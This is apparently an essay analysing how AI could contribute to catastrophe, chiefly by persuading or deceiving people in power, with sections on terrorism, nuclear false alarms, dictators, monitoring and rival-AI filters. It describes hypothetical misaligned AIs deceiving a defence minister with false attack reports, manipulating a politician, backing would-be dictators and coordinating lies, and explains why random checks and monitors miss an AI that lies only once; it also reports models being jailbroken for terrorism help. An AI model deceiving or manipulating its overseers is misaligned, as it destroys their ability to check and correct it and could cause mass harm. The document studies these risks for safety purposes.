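In *Existential Terrorism*, Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) consider the extreme case, in which terrorists cause human extinction or the worldwide collapse of civilisation. They think it almost certain that at least a handful of the eight billion people alive want this, whether from despair, delusion or a private system of belief. On this view, the world has survived because almost nobody has the means to destroy it. They quote the astronomer Martin Rees, who pointed out that if millions of people each had a finger on the button of a doomsday machine, one irrational person could kill everybody.

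An individual would find it very hard to kill everyone alone, and a group would have to share the motive, which is a much stricter requirement than one person having it. Most terrorists want something for their own people or country, and killing everyone would defeat that purpose. Kallenborn and Ackerman identify three kinds of belief that might unite a group around this goal. Some religious and apocalyptic groups think a corrupt world must perish before a better one can begin, though the more passive ones would rather wait for the end than cause it. Some extreme environmentalists want to remove humans for the sake of other species. One radical environmental group, RISE, planned to kill off humanity and repopulate the planet with a few chosen people, so it could not have used any method that left the Earth uninhabitable. The third kind is a philosophical view that reducing suffering matters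 above all else, which could make ending all human life seem kind, though no violent group is known to have adopted it.

The practical difficulties are just as great. Kallenborn and Ackerman think biological weapons are the only existing weapons that might threaten the whole species and that terrorists could plausibly make themselves, though only with extraordinary skill. Terrorists could never get enough nuclear weapons, so they would have to trick a state into using its arsenal or break into it. Sabotage takes less skill, but it only works if another disaster is already on its way, such as an asteroid that a space agency is about to deflect. Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that all of this is extremely unlikely in the near to medium term, though not impossible.

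Aum Shinrikyo came closer than almost any other group to having what it needed to kill on a mass scale. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, believed the group had to bring on an apocalyptic war. After it failed to win seats in Japan's parliament, it turned to violence and sought chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, as well as a device for causing earthquakes. It had thousands of members, including trained scientists, and most estimates put its assets in the hundreds of millions of dollars. It worked on biological weapons for years but killed no one with them. On 20 March 1995 its members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands.

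Aum had a motive, money and scientists, yet it killed far fewer people than some lone gunmen have. Its failure is limited evidence, since the group was badly run in many ways and biotechnology has become much easier to use since 1995. But it counts against the idea that a persuaded person with a chatbot would be close to causing a catastrophe, because Asahara had already persuaded his followers and the group still failed at means, the fourth of the five steps.

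### A calculation with invented figures

Chatbots have so many users that even a tiny effect could matter. If chatbots moved one in ten million of OpenAI's 1.2 billion weekly users to attempt mass violence, that would be 120 people. If one in a thousand of those people had the means to cause a catastrophe, the expected number with both the motive and the means would be 0.12. Apart from the number of users, these figures are hypothetical.

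An expected number of 0.12 means that if the same situation arose a hundred times, about twelve such people would appear in total. If users are independent, the chance of at least one is about 11 per cent. Both figures depend heavily on the inputs.

| Assumption | People moved to mass violence | Share of them with the means | Expected number with both | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
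| Starting figures | 120 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.12 | 11% |
| Chatbots move ten times as many people | 1,200 | 1 in 1,000 | 1.2 | 70% |
| Ten times as many of them have the means | 120 | 1 in 100 | 1.2 | 70% |
| Both | 1,200 | 1 in 100 | 12 | Over 99.9% |
| The means are a thousand times rarer | 120 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.00012 | About 0.01% |

One in a thousand is almost certainly too high for a catastrophe. If the 120 people whom chatbots moved were typical users, 1.2 million users would already have the means to cause mass death, and one of them would probably have done it by now. If only 1,000 people in the world could do it, and they were as likely as anyone else to be among the 120, the expected number of them in that group would be about 0.000015. The starting figures make more sense for an attack that kills dozens of people, which would be terrible but belongs to a different argument.

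People who have the means to cause a catastrophe may still fail. If one attempt in ten worked, the expected number of catastrophes would be a tenth of the figure in each row, or 0.012 with the starting figures. Judging by Aum's record, one in ten may be too high.

The rate of one in ten million is also a guess. At that rate, chatbots would have created the intention to attack in 120 people, but there are very few known cases in which someone seriously claims this happened. Some cases surely never become public, and the effect might grow as people spend more time with AI. To rule out a rate that high, researchers would have to follow about 30 million users and find no violence caused by chatbots.

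The calculation also leaves out anyone the chatbots talk out of violence. If they dissuaded 200 other people, there would be fewer attackers overall. But the risk of a mass killing could still rise if one of the 120 worked in a laboratory with dangerous pathogens and none of the 200 did.

### When one system supplies motive and means

The table treats motive and means as separate, but one AI could provide both in the same conversation, and the effects multiply. If AI made ten times as many people violent and gave the means to ten times as large a share of them, the expected number would rise a hundredfold, from 0.12 to 12. Klempner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability*, argues that a lack of ability has held back mass-casualty attacks more than a lack of motive, and that experts in preventing extremism fear AI is starting to supply that ability. If so, help with weapons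 is more dangerous than encouragement to violence.

The best experiment on this is fairly reassuring about older models. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong et al. (February 2026) ran a randomised trial with 153 novices in a laboratory. Help from AI models of mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether people completed a core set of biology tasks. A chatbot mostly helps people know what to do, which is a different skill from doing it by hand. But a trial of this size can miss a modest benefit, especially if few people finish the tasks with or without help. The trial also didn't test what AI could do for a trained biologist.

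Models have improved a great deal since then, and developers' own assessments have become less comforting. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) treats the model as having reached the lower of the company's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which covers existing weapons. In November Anthropic judged that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not reached the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with that judgement but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

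Kallenborn and Ackerman think that traditional methods are unlikely to produce a disease able to wipe out humanity, and that the danger lies in newly engineered ones. If they are right, help at the lower threshold could lead to attacks that kill many people, but extinction would probably require help at the higher one. Developers also add safeguards, so the public may not be able to get all the help a model is capable of giving. ICCT warns that terrorist groups get round these safeguards easily. When Tech Against Terrorism tested 27 models with terrorism-related requests, a third gave answers that would have helped, so an attacker refused by one model could try another.

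AI could also weaken the protection that comes from attackers needing a group. Asahara needed chemists, and each person he recruited might have had doubts, made a mistake or gone to the police. A capable AI might do the work of several specialists and never quit. Someone who wanted to destroy humanity could then act alone, so the handful of such individuals whom Kallenborn and Ackerman assume to exist would matter much more. They already have the motive, so the AI would not have to persuade anyone. This risk is serious, but it supports the argument about weapons rather than the one about persuasion.

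Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, describe a hypothetical future in which both effects grow together. People use AI to simulate the real world, compete online to commit the worst simulated atrocities, and gradually come to treat the destruction of humanity as a joke and then as a goal. Eventually, small groups with AI assistants attempt it. The story shows how a motive could spread without any AI intending it, but it offers no evidence that simulated violence has this effect. Evidence is most needed for the move from joke to goal.

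The calculation so far assumes that chatbots influence users roughly at random. A misaligned AI or a malicious user could instead target people who have the means to kill on a mass scale. If there were 1,000 such people and an AI could win over one in a hundred, it would have ten recruits without radicalising anyone else. These people would be harder to win over than the average user, since many have passed security checks and work with colleagues who would notice a change in them. An AI would probably have more success misleading them about what they were doing than trying to make them want mass death.

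## Deceiving people who hold power

The AI advising the defence minister doesn't have to stir up hatred or overcome anyone's conscience, because the minister and the officers who would carry out the strike all think they are protecting their country. It doesn't have to be eloquent either. A false report of an attack can be as dull as every other report the minister reads, and may work better that way. But the deception works only if she believes the report and nobody can check it in time.

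### An adviser that is nearly always right

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* gives the fullest argument that an AI could deceive people who hold power. Its writer has run exercises in which players act out the arrival of very powerful AI, and thinks most players underestimate how persuasive such systems would be. In the essay's story, an AI takes about a month to turn a politician against his aide. It raises the subject in its usual helpful tone. His chief of staff mentions that the aide has hardly been in the office. An AI fabricates a think-tank report that makes the aide's foreign policy advice look poor. Voters' emails, some of them fake, demand action on an issue the aide told him to ignore. When he asks the AI for the other side of the case, it gives him the weakest arguments it can find. He also remembers that ignoring its warning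 about an infrastructure bill cost his state $40 million in emergency repairs.

The argument behind the story has four premises.

1. The adviser is usually right, even when it says something surprising.
2. Relying on it pays.
3. Checking everything it says would take more time than the politician has.
4. A false claim from the adviser looks just like a true one.

If all four hold, one false claim among many true ones will probably get through.

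Random checks are much more likely to catch an AI that lies often than one that lies once. Suppose the minister's adviser makes 20 claims a day, or 14,600 in two years, and her staff pick one in twenty at random and check it thoroughly. If the adviser lies once, they have a 95 per cent chance of missing it. If it lies fifty times, the chance that they miss every lie is about 8 per cent.

Her staff could check the most important claims instead. This would help with a report of an attack, if they had time. It would help less with a rumour about an aide, because the rumour would look like a minor staffing matter, even though the aide might be the one who would have questioned the report.

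A weakness in the premise about the adviser's record is that the minister can check the adviser's reliability only on questions whose answers she later finds out. She can see whether a budget added up or a predicted coup happened, but a leader who attacks first may never learn whether the enemy was about to strike. Two years of good advice about budgets may therefore be weak evidence that the adviser is reliable on war.

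The essay's conclusion is also fairly modest. Its writer thinks a powerful AI could get most people to do something "slightly crazy", such as turning against a loyal aide, but doubts that it could convince them that 1 + 1 = 3. Starting a nuclear war is much more extreme than turning against an aide. How well the argument applies to the minister depends on how believable an attack already seems to her, so it is much stronger during a crisis than in calmer times. It also assumes that the AI is trying hard to deceive and that its developers' training has failed to prevent this, which the writer accepts is a pessimistic case.

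### Will governments adopt AI too slowly?

The US Department of Defense has adopted generative AI quickly, despite governments' reputation for adopting technology slowly. This matters because an AI can't mislead officials who don't use it. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*, reports that about 80,000 of the department's staff were using generative AI when the second Trump administration began. By September 2026, 1.7 million of its 3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform, and about 500,000 were using it nearly every day. Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reports a higher figure. The department has also added Grok, as planned, along with ChatGPT, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*.

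Most of these people have no say over nuclear weapons, so they aren't in the minister's position. The department introduced the platform for office work, but that includes writing what powerful people read. Pentagon officials have boasted of using AI to produce reports to Congress (Hale 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*). The department also plans to put the most advanced models on its secret and top-secret networks. The essay on the misled politician mentions a senior US general who said that he and "Chat" had become "really close lately".

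So the objection that adoption will be slow looks weak for access to people in power generally, though it still has some force for decisions about nuclear weapons. An AI adviser doesn't need an official role in those decisions to influence them if it already shapes what the minister knows.

AI is limited by its abilities as well as its access. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) summarises the view of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that current systems can't make humanity lose control. To do so, they would have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions, evading oversight, resisting shutdown and gaining access to real-world systems. That judgement is based on research from before December 2025, and models have improved a lot since then. Governments are also giving AI some access to real-world systems.

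### Do people believe only what it pays them to believe?

People often reject claims that would be bad for them to accept, and a politician has strong reasons not to want his aide to be a traitor. The essay argues that he also has a general reason to believe whatever his AI tells him, because believing it has worked so well. It lists eight influences on belief: the source's record, other people's opinions, authorities' opinions, repetition, self-interest, identity, evidence, and the person's effort to find the truth. The writer thinks the last would be the hardest for an AI to exploit, but doubts that most officials would make the effort.

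This answer overestimates how much a good record makes people believe an adviser. In 1941 Stalin dismissed repeated warnings, many of them accurate, that Germany was about to invade. He had sources who had served him well, but he still didn't believe what he didn't want to hear. Leaders could also disbelieve an AI adviser with an excellent record when it told the truth, let alone when it lied.

This resistance protects leaders mainly from claims they dislike. Stalin was much more willing to believe reports of plots against him. Propaganda in Germany also worked best on people who were already hostile, so an AI would probably do best with a false claim that its target already half believed. A minister who has feared a neighbouring country for years may need very little persuading that it is about to attack.

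### Backing ambitious people

An AI could help someone gain power instead of misleading someone who already holds it. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* makes this its main proposal, and Cortés's conquest of Mexico suggests something similar. Dictators have taken over states with ordinary human abilities, so an AI would need to be only a little more persuasive than they were. Twentieth-century dictators could order their subjects to build whatever their armies needed, including, in Stalin's case, the atomic bomb. The paper argues that this much power would be enough for an AI that planned to do without humans eventually. Modern surveillance would also make it easier for a dictator to check that subordinates obeyed.

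However, surveillance would help the dictator control his officials without helping the AI control him. He could take the AI's advice while rising to power and ignore it once he was in control. To keep its influence, the AI would have to remain indispensable to him or mislead him about what its advice would lead to. It would then be a trusted adviser again, and the dictator might believe throughout that he was the one using the AI.

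One reader of the essay asks what an AI would do with a state while it still needed humans to keep everything running. Another replies that it would convince everyone that AI was safe, speed up the production of robots that could replace human workers, and then take over. In that plan, any killing would happen after the persuasion and by other means.

The friend whose view the essay disputes thinks rivals would notice and adapt. A commenter goes further, suggesting that if AI made everyone more persuasive, more people would compete for power and spread it more evenly. That could happen if the competitors had equally good AI systems and each system served its user. But if several competitors relied on one AI with aims of its own, their competition would offer little protection.

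Another objection is that dictators succeeded because of their circumstances. Lenin failed for years until a world war gave him an opportunity. The essay's writer replies that an AI could wait for an opportunity too, or push a stable society towards a crisis, and that AI may cause a crisis anyway by putting people out of work. But waiting would be harder for an AI than it was for Lenin, because developers often replace their models. An AI that waited ten years would need its successors to share its aims.

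A list of dictators, like a list of conquerors, leaves out everyone who failed. The writer accepts that most ambitious people fail, but points out that dictators tend to be unusually open about wanting power, and that Lenin and Hitler wrote about their plans years in advance. If success were pure luck, dictators would be no more ambitious than anyone else.

This is a fair argument that ambition helps, but not that it usually succeeds. Imagine a country of 10 million people in which 10,000 are as ambitious as Lenin. Over a long period ten people become dictators, and nine of them come from the ambitious group. An ambitious person is then about 9,000 times more likely than anyone else to become a dictator, but still has less than a one in a thousand chance. An AI that backed one such person would almost certainly fail, and one that backed hundreds would have to keep hundreds of people quiet.

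The essay also treats people who developed delusions after talking to chatbots as evidence that AI can already recruit helpers. But people in crisis are poorly suited to helping take over a state. A commenter imagines a likeable AI that attracts talented young professionals instead, but admits that this group seems surprisingly resistant to becoming attached to chatbots.

Backing a human proxy therefore seems possible in a country already in crisis. But it would take years and much of it would happen in public, whereas a false report to the minister could do its damage in one night.

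### Three nuclear false alarms

People in the minister's position have received false reports of nuclear attack. Nobody was trying to deceive them, but the cases show what keeps people from acting on a false report when they have only minutes to decide.

On 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD, the US and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed a huge Soviet attack on the way. Ten fighter aircraft took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* gives the usual account, that a technician had loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) disputes this. It says that engineers were testing the computers with software that simulated an attack, that the simulation somehow reached the live display,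 and that NORAD could never reproduce the fault.

The defence secretary, Harold Brown, explained what had gone right in a memo to President Carter, which accompanies a covering note by Odom (1979), *NORAD False Alarm*. Within a minute, officers at other command centres saw that the warning didn't match the data coming directly from the sensors. NORAD's display showed more than 200 missiles coming from submarines, but the radars were working normally and had detected none, and the satellites had detected no launches. In less than six minutes, an emergency conference decided that the warning was false.

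Brown's account may be too reassuring. The headline of a later National Security Archive collection says that eight minutes after the screens showed 1,400 missiles, NORAD concluded that an attack was under way. The two accounts can't both be quite right, and Brown had a reason to make the system look good.

The next summer, a computer chip worth less than 50 cents began putting the digit 2 into messages that should have reported zero missiles. Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russia's nuclear forces, reconstructs the events in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023). On 3 June a display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, showed two missiles and then, 18 seconds later, 200. By one account, its staff phoned NORAD and heard there was no sign of a launch. They ordered the bomber crews to start their engines anyway. The alarm lasted 33 minutes. Three days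 later, the staff sent the crews to their aircraft again, even though everyone knew by then the system was faulty.

Podvig finds it telling that the officers gave so much weight to a display of random numbers even though they could see that the satellites and radars had detected nothing. He asks what they would have done if the screen had shown an assessment by a sophisticated AI. Phoning NORAD might not have settled the matter if nobody there knew how the AI had reached its conclusion.

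One of these alarms nearly reached the president. Robert Gates, who later ran the CIA, wrote that William Odom called Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning. Odom, who was Brzezinski's military assistant, told him that the Soviet Union had launched about 250 missiles. Brzezinski asked for confirmation, and Odom called back to say that the number was 2,200. One minute before Brzezinski meant to call the president, Odom called again and said that no other warning system had reported a launch. The Archive's 2012 account dates this to November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980, a date that better fits the numbers on the displays. In either case, the second call must have sounded like confirmation, though its missile count probably came from the same faulty computers as the first.

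The best-known false alarm was on the Soviet side. Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of a bunker near Moscow when a satellite indicated that the United States had launched a missile, then four more. Petrov decided the alarm was false because he thought nobody would start a war with just five missiles. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* adds that he distrusted the new satellites and that ground radar showed nothing unusual. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, think high clouds over a missile base in Montana had reflected sunlight into the satellite's sensors.

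Petrov probably wasn't the only person who could have kept the alarm from leading to war. At least three more levels of command had to assess the alarm, and the Soviet Union planned to retaliate only after nuclear weapons had exploded on its territory.

### Could a deceiver have supplied the missing confirmation?

A deceiver would have avoided some of the flaws that gave these alarms away.

| What helped people doubt the alarm | When | How well it would work against a capable deceiver |
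|---|---|---|
| Satellites or radars separate from the source of the alarm | 1979, 1980 and 1983 | Well, unless the deceiver also controls what people hear from them |
| An attack too small to make sense | 1983 | Badly, because the deceiver would know what a real attack looks like |
| Distrust of the equipment | 1983 | Badly, if the deceiver has spent years earning trust |
| Low political tension | 1979 | Badly, if the deceiver waits for a crisis |

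Separate sensors protect people only if they are independent. Suppose each of two warning systems gives a false alarm one night in a thousand. If they are independent, both will give one on the same night only once in a million nights. If both pass on data from a single source, that will happen one night in a thousand. Brown credited the direct links between the sensors and the command centres with preventing a disaster. A minister who reads everything through one AI has no such links, and six reports that agree may all come from the same source.

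The American officers also had a lot of practice at doubting alarms. In 1979 and 1980 they held between 1,500 and 2,000 low-level conferences a year about signals that might have been missiles, and fewer than 100 of those signals a year seemed to threaten North America. The minister has had no such practice, because her adviser has been right for two years.

All of these alarms ended without a launch, which is some evidence that the safeguards work. But that evidence is limited, because if one of them had led to a nuclear war, there might be nobody left to write about it. The political scientist Scott Sagan argues that the American alarms could have gone much worse if they had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious crisis. A deceiver could deliberately cause a false alarm at such a time, while a faulty chip would do so only by chance.

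The Soviet plan to wait also suggests an exception to another claim in the essay on the misled politician, that people who distrust their AI will be slower than their rivals and lose to them. A nuclear power that is confident it can retaliate after an attack doesn't have to act on a warning, so it can be slow to make the decision where a mistake would be worst. The claim may still be true of elections and budgets.

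### Would it kill everyone?

A nuclear war that began with a false report would be a catastrophe, but it would probably not cause human extinction. In 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute that advises the US military, published a study of extinction risk from AI. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that his team looked for any scenario in which AI would conclusively threaten the whole species. They concluded that firing all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads would most likely leave survivors. Engineered diseases or very powerful greenhouse gases might kill everyone, though causing extinction with either would be extremely difficult.

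RAND's team found that an AI would need four things to cause extinction: the goal of doing so, control over key physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people so that they help it and don't discover the plan, and the ability to keep operating without humans. Persuasion or deception alone would therefore not be nearly enough, by RAND's account.

The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports that the study divides the deception that might lead to nuclear war into two kinds. "Soft" disinformation consists of messages about an enemy that convince leaders they have to strike. "Hard" disinformation consists of false technical data or signals, like those the minister's adviser gives her. An AI could combine the two by spending a year making a neighbour seem hostile and then sending a false warning.

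The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works on threats to humanity's survival, objected to RAND's conclusion in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. It argues that an AI wouldn't have to kill everyone to take over. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after Germany bombed Rotterdam and killed about 1,150 people, roughly one in 8,000 of the population. Once an AI had control, it could take as long as it liked to kill everyone else.

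This is a good reply to RAND's calculations, which concern how hard it would be to kill everyone directly. It is weaker as an argument about persuasion, because the Dutch surrendered to an army that had just destroyed a city, whereas an AI with no army would first need somebody to give it one. The Observatory also points out that RAND's full report takes seriously the possibility of deceiving people with authority over nuclear weapons. The report says this would fall short of extinction only because a single nuclear winter would probably leave survivors, which offers little reassurance about mass death.

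### Honest advice that is wrong

An AI could also lead a government into catastrophe without deceiving anyone. Suppose the minister's AI adviser sincerely concludes that a small strike now would prevent a larger war later. It gives her all its evidence, including the evidence against its view, and makes a better argument than any of her generals can. She orders the strike, but the adviser is wrong and the strike starts the larger war.

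Training could produce an adviser like this by accident. When a question has a clear answer, developers can reward a model for getting it right. On questions of strategy or ethics, they often have to rely on experts' opinions of its arguments, so the model may learn to convince experts rather than to be correct. The adviser would be excellent at everything the minister could check, so she would naturally trust it on the things she couldn't.

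An honest adviser's mistake should be easier to find than a lie, because the adviser would show its reasoning and help anyone looking for an error. It also wouldn't time its mistake to do the most harm. But some of the usual checks wouldn't catch the mistake. An analyst who examined the satellite pictures would find them genuine, and a second copy of the same model would probably make the same mistake. People might also be less careful with an AI they knew was honest.

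If several governments used the same model, they could all make the same mistake at once. Sharing a model might help in some crises, since two enemies who received the same account of the facts would be less likely to misread each other. Sharing one would be much more dangerous if the model was wrong about when threats work, because each side could then follow the model's advice and expect the other to back down.

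A very persuasive AI could also convince leaders of a badly mistaken moral view about whose lives matter, or about what present people owe to future ones. Leaders might then build that view into laws and institutions that are hard to change. The harm could take decades to appear, and the people responsible might never recognise it as harm.

Developers could try to make AI systems better at being right than at being convincing, for example by penalising a model in training whenever it persuades someone of a provably false claim. This would be hard to apply to questions about war and ethics, where developers usually can't prove an answer wrong.

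## Would other people, rival AIs and institutions stop it?

If the defence minister urges a first strike because of a false report, other people can still refuse to launch it. Many people who aren't worried about AI persuasion rely on this kind of correction, which is the last of the five steps. They expect opponents to argue back, other AI systems to screen out manipulation, or the truth to emerge. Developers and regulators could also act earlier, by testing a model for dangerous persuasive power before they let anyone depend on it.

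### A crowd tries to persuade one man

In June 2025 a man who writes a newsletter for Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events, opened a market on how he would settle that same market at the end of the month. He promised to try very hard to settle it as NO, but invited users to talk him into YES by any method short of violence or other crimes. Yudkowsky had suggested, apparently as a joke, using this sort of market to test whether an AI was superhuman at persuasion. The newsletter writer wanted to see what humans could do first.

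A couple of hundred people placed bets. Some who wanted a YES threatened to give the writer bad ratings or to eat a lot of meat to spite vegans, and one threatened to cut off his own toes. Others offered cat pictures or supplies for an orphanage. The most persistent user sent the writer long messages every day, some aggressive and some friendly, and was quite pleasant when they later met in person. On the last day, several users pledged money to charity, and the persistent user, who had a side bet with his own son, explained how a YES would become part of family lore. The writer fell asleep early, woke to many messages and settled the market as YES. The pledges came to about $4,000, though he thought half of that might have gone to charity anyway.

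He concluded that persuasion works like a thermostat. The harder the YES side pushed, the harder the NO side pushed back, and both sides could use the same bribes and threats. He therefore thinks that if an AI flooded social media with mildly persuasive political messages, people could easily counter it by using another AI to do the same.

But he gave way despite getting far more pushback than most people would. He got it because the persuasion happened in public, where opponents could see it and answer it. The market also gave them a financial reason to answer, because bets on YES raise the payout for NO, and anyone who bets on NO gains by arguing back. The minister's adviser works in private, and nobody has bet against it. The hospital staff would have a very strong reason to argue with the lonely man's chatbot, but they don't know about the conversation.

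The experiment is one case, and the subject chose himself. He had almost nothing to lose by saying YES, and he admitted that he hadn't wanted to be impossible to persuade, since that would have made the exercise pointless. One reader told him that his price was low and that someone who held out would have drawn the opposite lessons. The pledges also worked partly as payment, though the money went to charity. Still, he later thought that at the start he would have put his chance of giving in at about 20 per cent. The case shows, as the AI-box games did, that someone who has promised to resist can misjudge what will move him.

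The same reader pointed out that peer pressure works the opposite way to a thermostat. When someone urges a friend to have a beer, the harder they push, the more people join in. Something like this happened at Jonestown when members shouted down Christine Miller. Pushback seems most likely when onlookers have something to lose and feel safe objecting. A cabinet that believes missiles are on the way has a lot to lose, but a minister who doubts the warning may be afraid to slow everyone down.

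### AI assistants as spam filters

Yann LeCun expects people's AI assistants to protect them from persuasion by other AI systems. In March 2024, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him whether an AI that could convince people of anything would be comparable to a nuclear weapon. LeCun said no, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. He argued that if Vladimir Putin built a system to talk every American into voting his way, it would reach only their AI assistants, which would be at least as smart. An assistant would recognise the attempt and hide it, as a filter hides spam email.

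He also thinks that attackers will never get far ahead, because AI improves gradually and discoveries spread fast. He says, for example, that others reproduced AlphaGo, a program that played the board game Go, within three months. In what he calls a cat and mouse game, defenders would counter any advance in attack.

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break arguments from Fridman's podcast, including LeCun's, into their premises. They compared LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control of a superintelligence is impossible. Both men regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. If this analysis is right, evidence could settle much of their disagreement. The filter would protect the minister only if her assistant is capable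 enough, is loyal to her and sees the message, and if she believes its warnings.

The assistant may not need to be as capable as the attacker. A filter can block every unknown sender without understanding their messages. But attackers could have better models than defenders for a while. In August 2026, OpenAI thought its Astra model might have reached the company's highest danger level for hacking, but the model was still in development and customers could not yet use it as an assistant. A lead of a few weeks might be too short to change the result of an election, but it would be long enough to send a single false warning.

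AI systems already guard against other AI systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes automated monitors that inspect a model's internal activity and its actions, using roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity they monitor. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the monitors finding something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes. That may be quick enough to limit a data theft, but the minister has only minutes. The monitors also look for behaviour such as unauthorised access and destructive actions, which are easier to define than manipulation.

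A bigger problem for LeCun's argument is that the assistant may not be loyal. He imagines a hostile AI attacking from outside, but the minister's adviser is her own assistant, and it is the one deceiving her. The lonely man's chatbot is loyal only in the sense that it gives him what he wants. LeCun does worry about assistants that serve somebody else. He thinks the greatest danger from AI is that a few companies will control what everyone reads, and he wants open-source models so that people can choose from many different assistants. This would make it harder for one bad model to mislead everyone, but it would also let the lonely man pick an assistant that shares his view of the hospital.

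A rival AI may not see the evidence it needs to expose a lie. LeCun expects assistants to handle all our dealings with the digital world, but in the story of the misled politician, one piece of evidence against the aide was a remark by the chief of staff, which a rival AI might not have access to. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* adds that rival AIs might not expose each other, because systems with different goals could still gain by cooperating. It suggests placing AIs with conflicting goals where they can catch each other's lies. It also advises governments not to give copies of one model a huge shared memory, which would help them coordinate a deception. That is sensible advice, though a memory shared across departments would also make an adviser more useful.

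The minister also has to believe the warning, which will be hard if most warnings are wrong. Suppose her second assistant screens 1,000 messages a day, of which one in 100,000 is seriously manipulative, and that it catches 99 per cent of those but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the honest ones. It would flag about ten honest messages every day and catch a manipulative one about every hundred days. Only about one flag in a thousand would be right, so she would soon stop reading them. If the assistant hid the flagged messages instead, as LeCun proposes, she would lose about ten honest messages a day, and one of them might be a colleague's warning about her adviser.

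If the two AIs argued openly, she might start to distrust both, trust one far more than the other, or dismiss the dispute as a typical AI mistake. But in a nuclear crisis, if the government had a rule against striking first unless independent sources agreed, the second AI would only have to raise doubt to prevent a first strike. American officers had this kind of protection during the false alarm of 1979.

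### Does the truth come out in time?

A lie about the real world has to fit with many other facts, and some people will know it is false. The politician's aide knows what he has and hasn't done, and so do the people who worked with him. In the experiments on conspiracy theories, an immediate rebuttal left people believing the theory less than they had at the start.

In an online discussion in 2020, Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote the essay on Cortés, said that true claims seem to have an advantage overall in science, business, the stock market and sports betting, but not in religion or politics. A likely reason is that a gambler who is wrong loses money and finds out quickly, whereas a voter, or the minister if she gets her first strike, may never find out.

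A reader was more hopeful than Kokotajlo. The reader argued that a few powerful groups control each new medium at first, but other voices then join, and accurate ones gain ground because people want to know the truth. The reader thought, without data, that this had happened with print and radio. Kokotajlo answered, also without data, that almost the whole world was already on social media and he saw no sign of it happening there.

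The essay on the misled politician argues that corrections may never reach him, because the AI decides what he reads and can summarise a critic's memo unfairly. Corrections that do reach him may not convince him. If an aide loses his job and marches into the office to protest, the politician hears one argument against the many he has already accepted, and may carry on as before. The essay also cites tobacco executives, who maintained for a long time that smoking was safe. This isn't a very good example, because the executives had money at stake and may not have believed what they were saying. It is better evidence of how slowly the truth can win, since it took decades for most people to accept that smoking kills.

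How quickly people learn the truth therefore matters more than whether they eventually learn it. The aide might clear his name within months, which would be soon enough if the only harm was to his career. A slow takeover of a state through human allies would give journalists and rivals years to discover it, but it would also give the AI years to discredit them. The false report of an attack could cause a catastrophe even if it were exposed within an hour.

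The essay proposes that outside researchers test models for honesty and publicize it widely when one lies. It also suggests that an official who notices a lie could tell the developer, who could train the model to stop repeating it. That might be easier than convincing the rest of the government. But like random checks, both ideas would do little against an AI that lies only once.

### Persuasion tools and public reasoning

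AI persuasion could also lead to catastrophe by making a whole society worse at correcting its mistakes. Kokotajlo made this argument in 2020, discussing software that tests which messages work, feeds that choose what people read, chatbots with millions of users, and coaches that tell a human persuader what to say next. He expected these tools to improve gradually and defences to improve too, so he thought the overall damage to public reasoning would probably be modest. But he thought even modest damage could raise the risk of a world war, revolution, sectarian conflict or terrorism, and make people slower to deal with the dangers of AI.

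He thought the tools might outpace the defences partly because the tools learn faster. People have learned to recognise many old tricks. But past propagandists had to wait a long time to find out what worked, while AI tools can learn constantly from millions of conversations. He also expected large ideologies to benefit most, because they have more money and data, so that the world would end up with fewer, stronger ideologies.

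Kokotajlo thought it would be a big deal if a tool made ideas spread just 10 per cent better. This is true of ideas that are already close to spreading by themselves. Suppose each believer converts 0.95 people on average. A hundred believers will lead to about 2,000 in total before the idea dies out. If a tool raises the rate by 10 per cent, to 1.045, each round of converts is larger than the last, and the idea spreads until people who might accept it start to run out. But if each believer converts only 0.5 people, the same improvement raises the total from 200 to about 222.

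His historical evidence is thin. He mentions suggestions that the printing press helped to cause Europe's religious wars and that radio helped totalitarian movements. The German studies support the point about radio, but they also show that radio lost the Nazis votes while the democratic government controlled it. His claim that public reasoning had got worse in the previous decade or so was only an impression.

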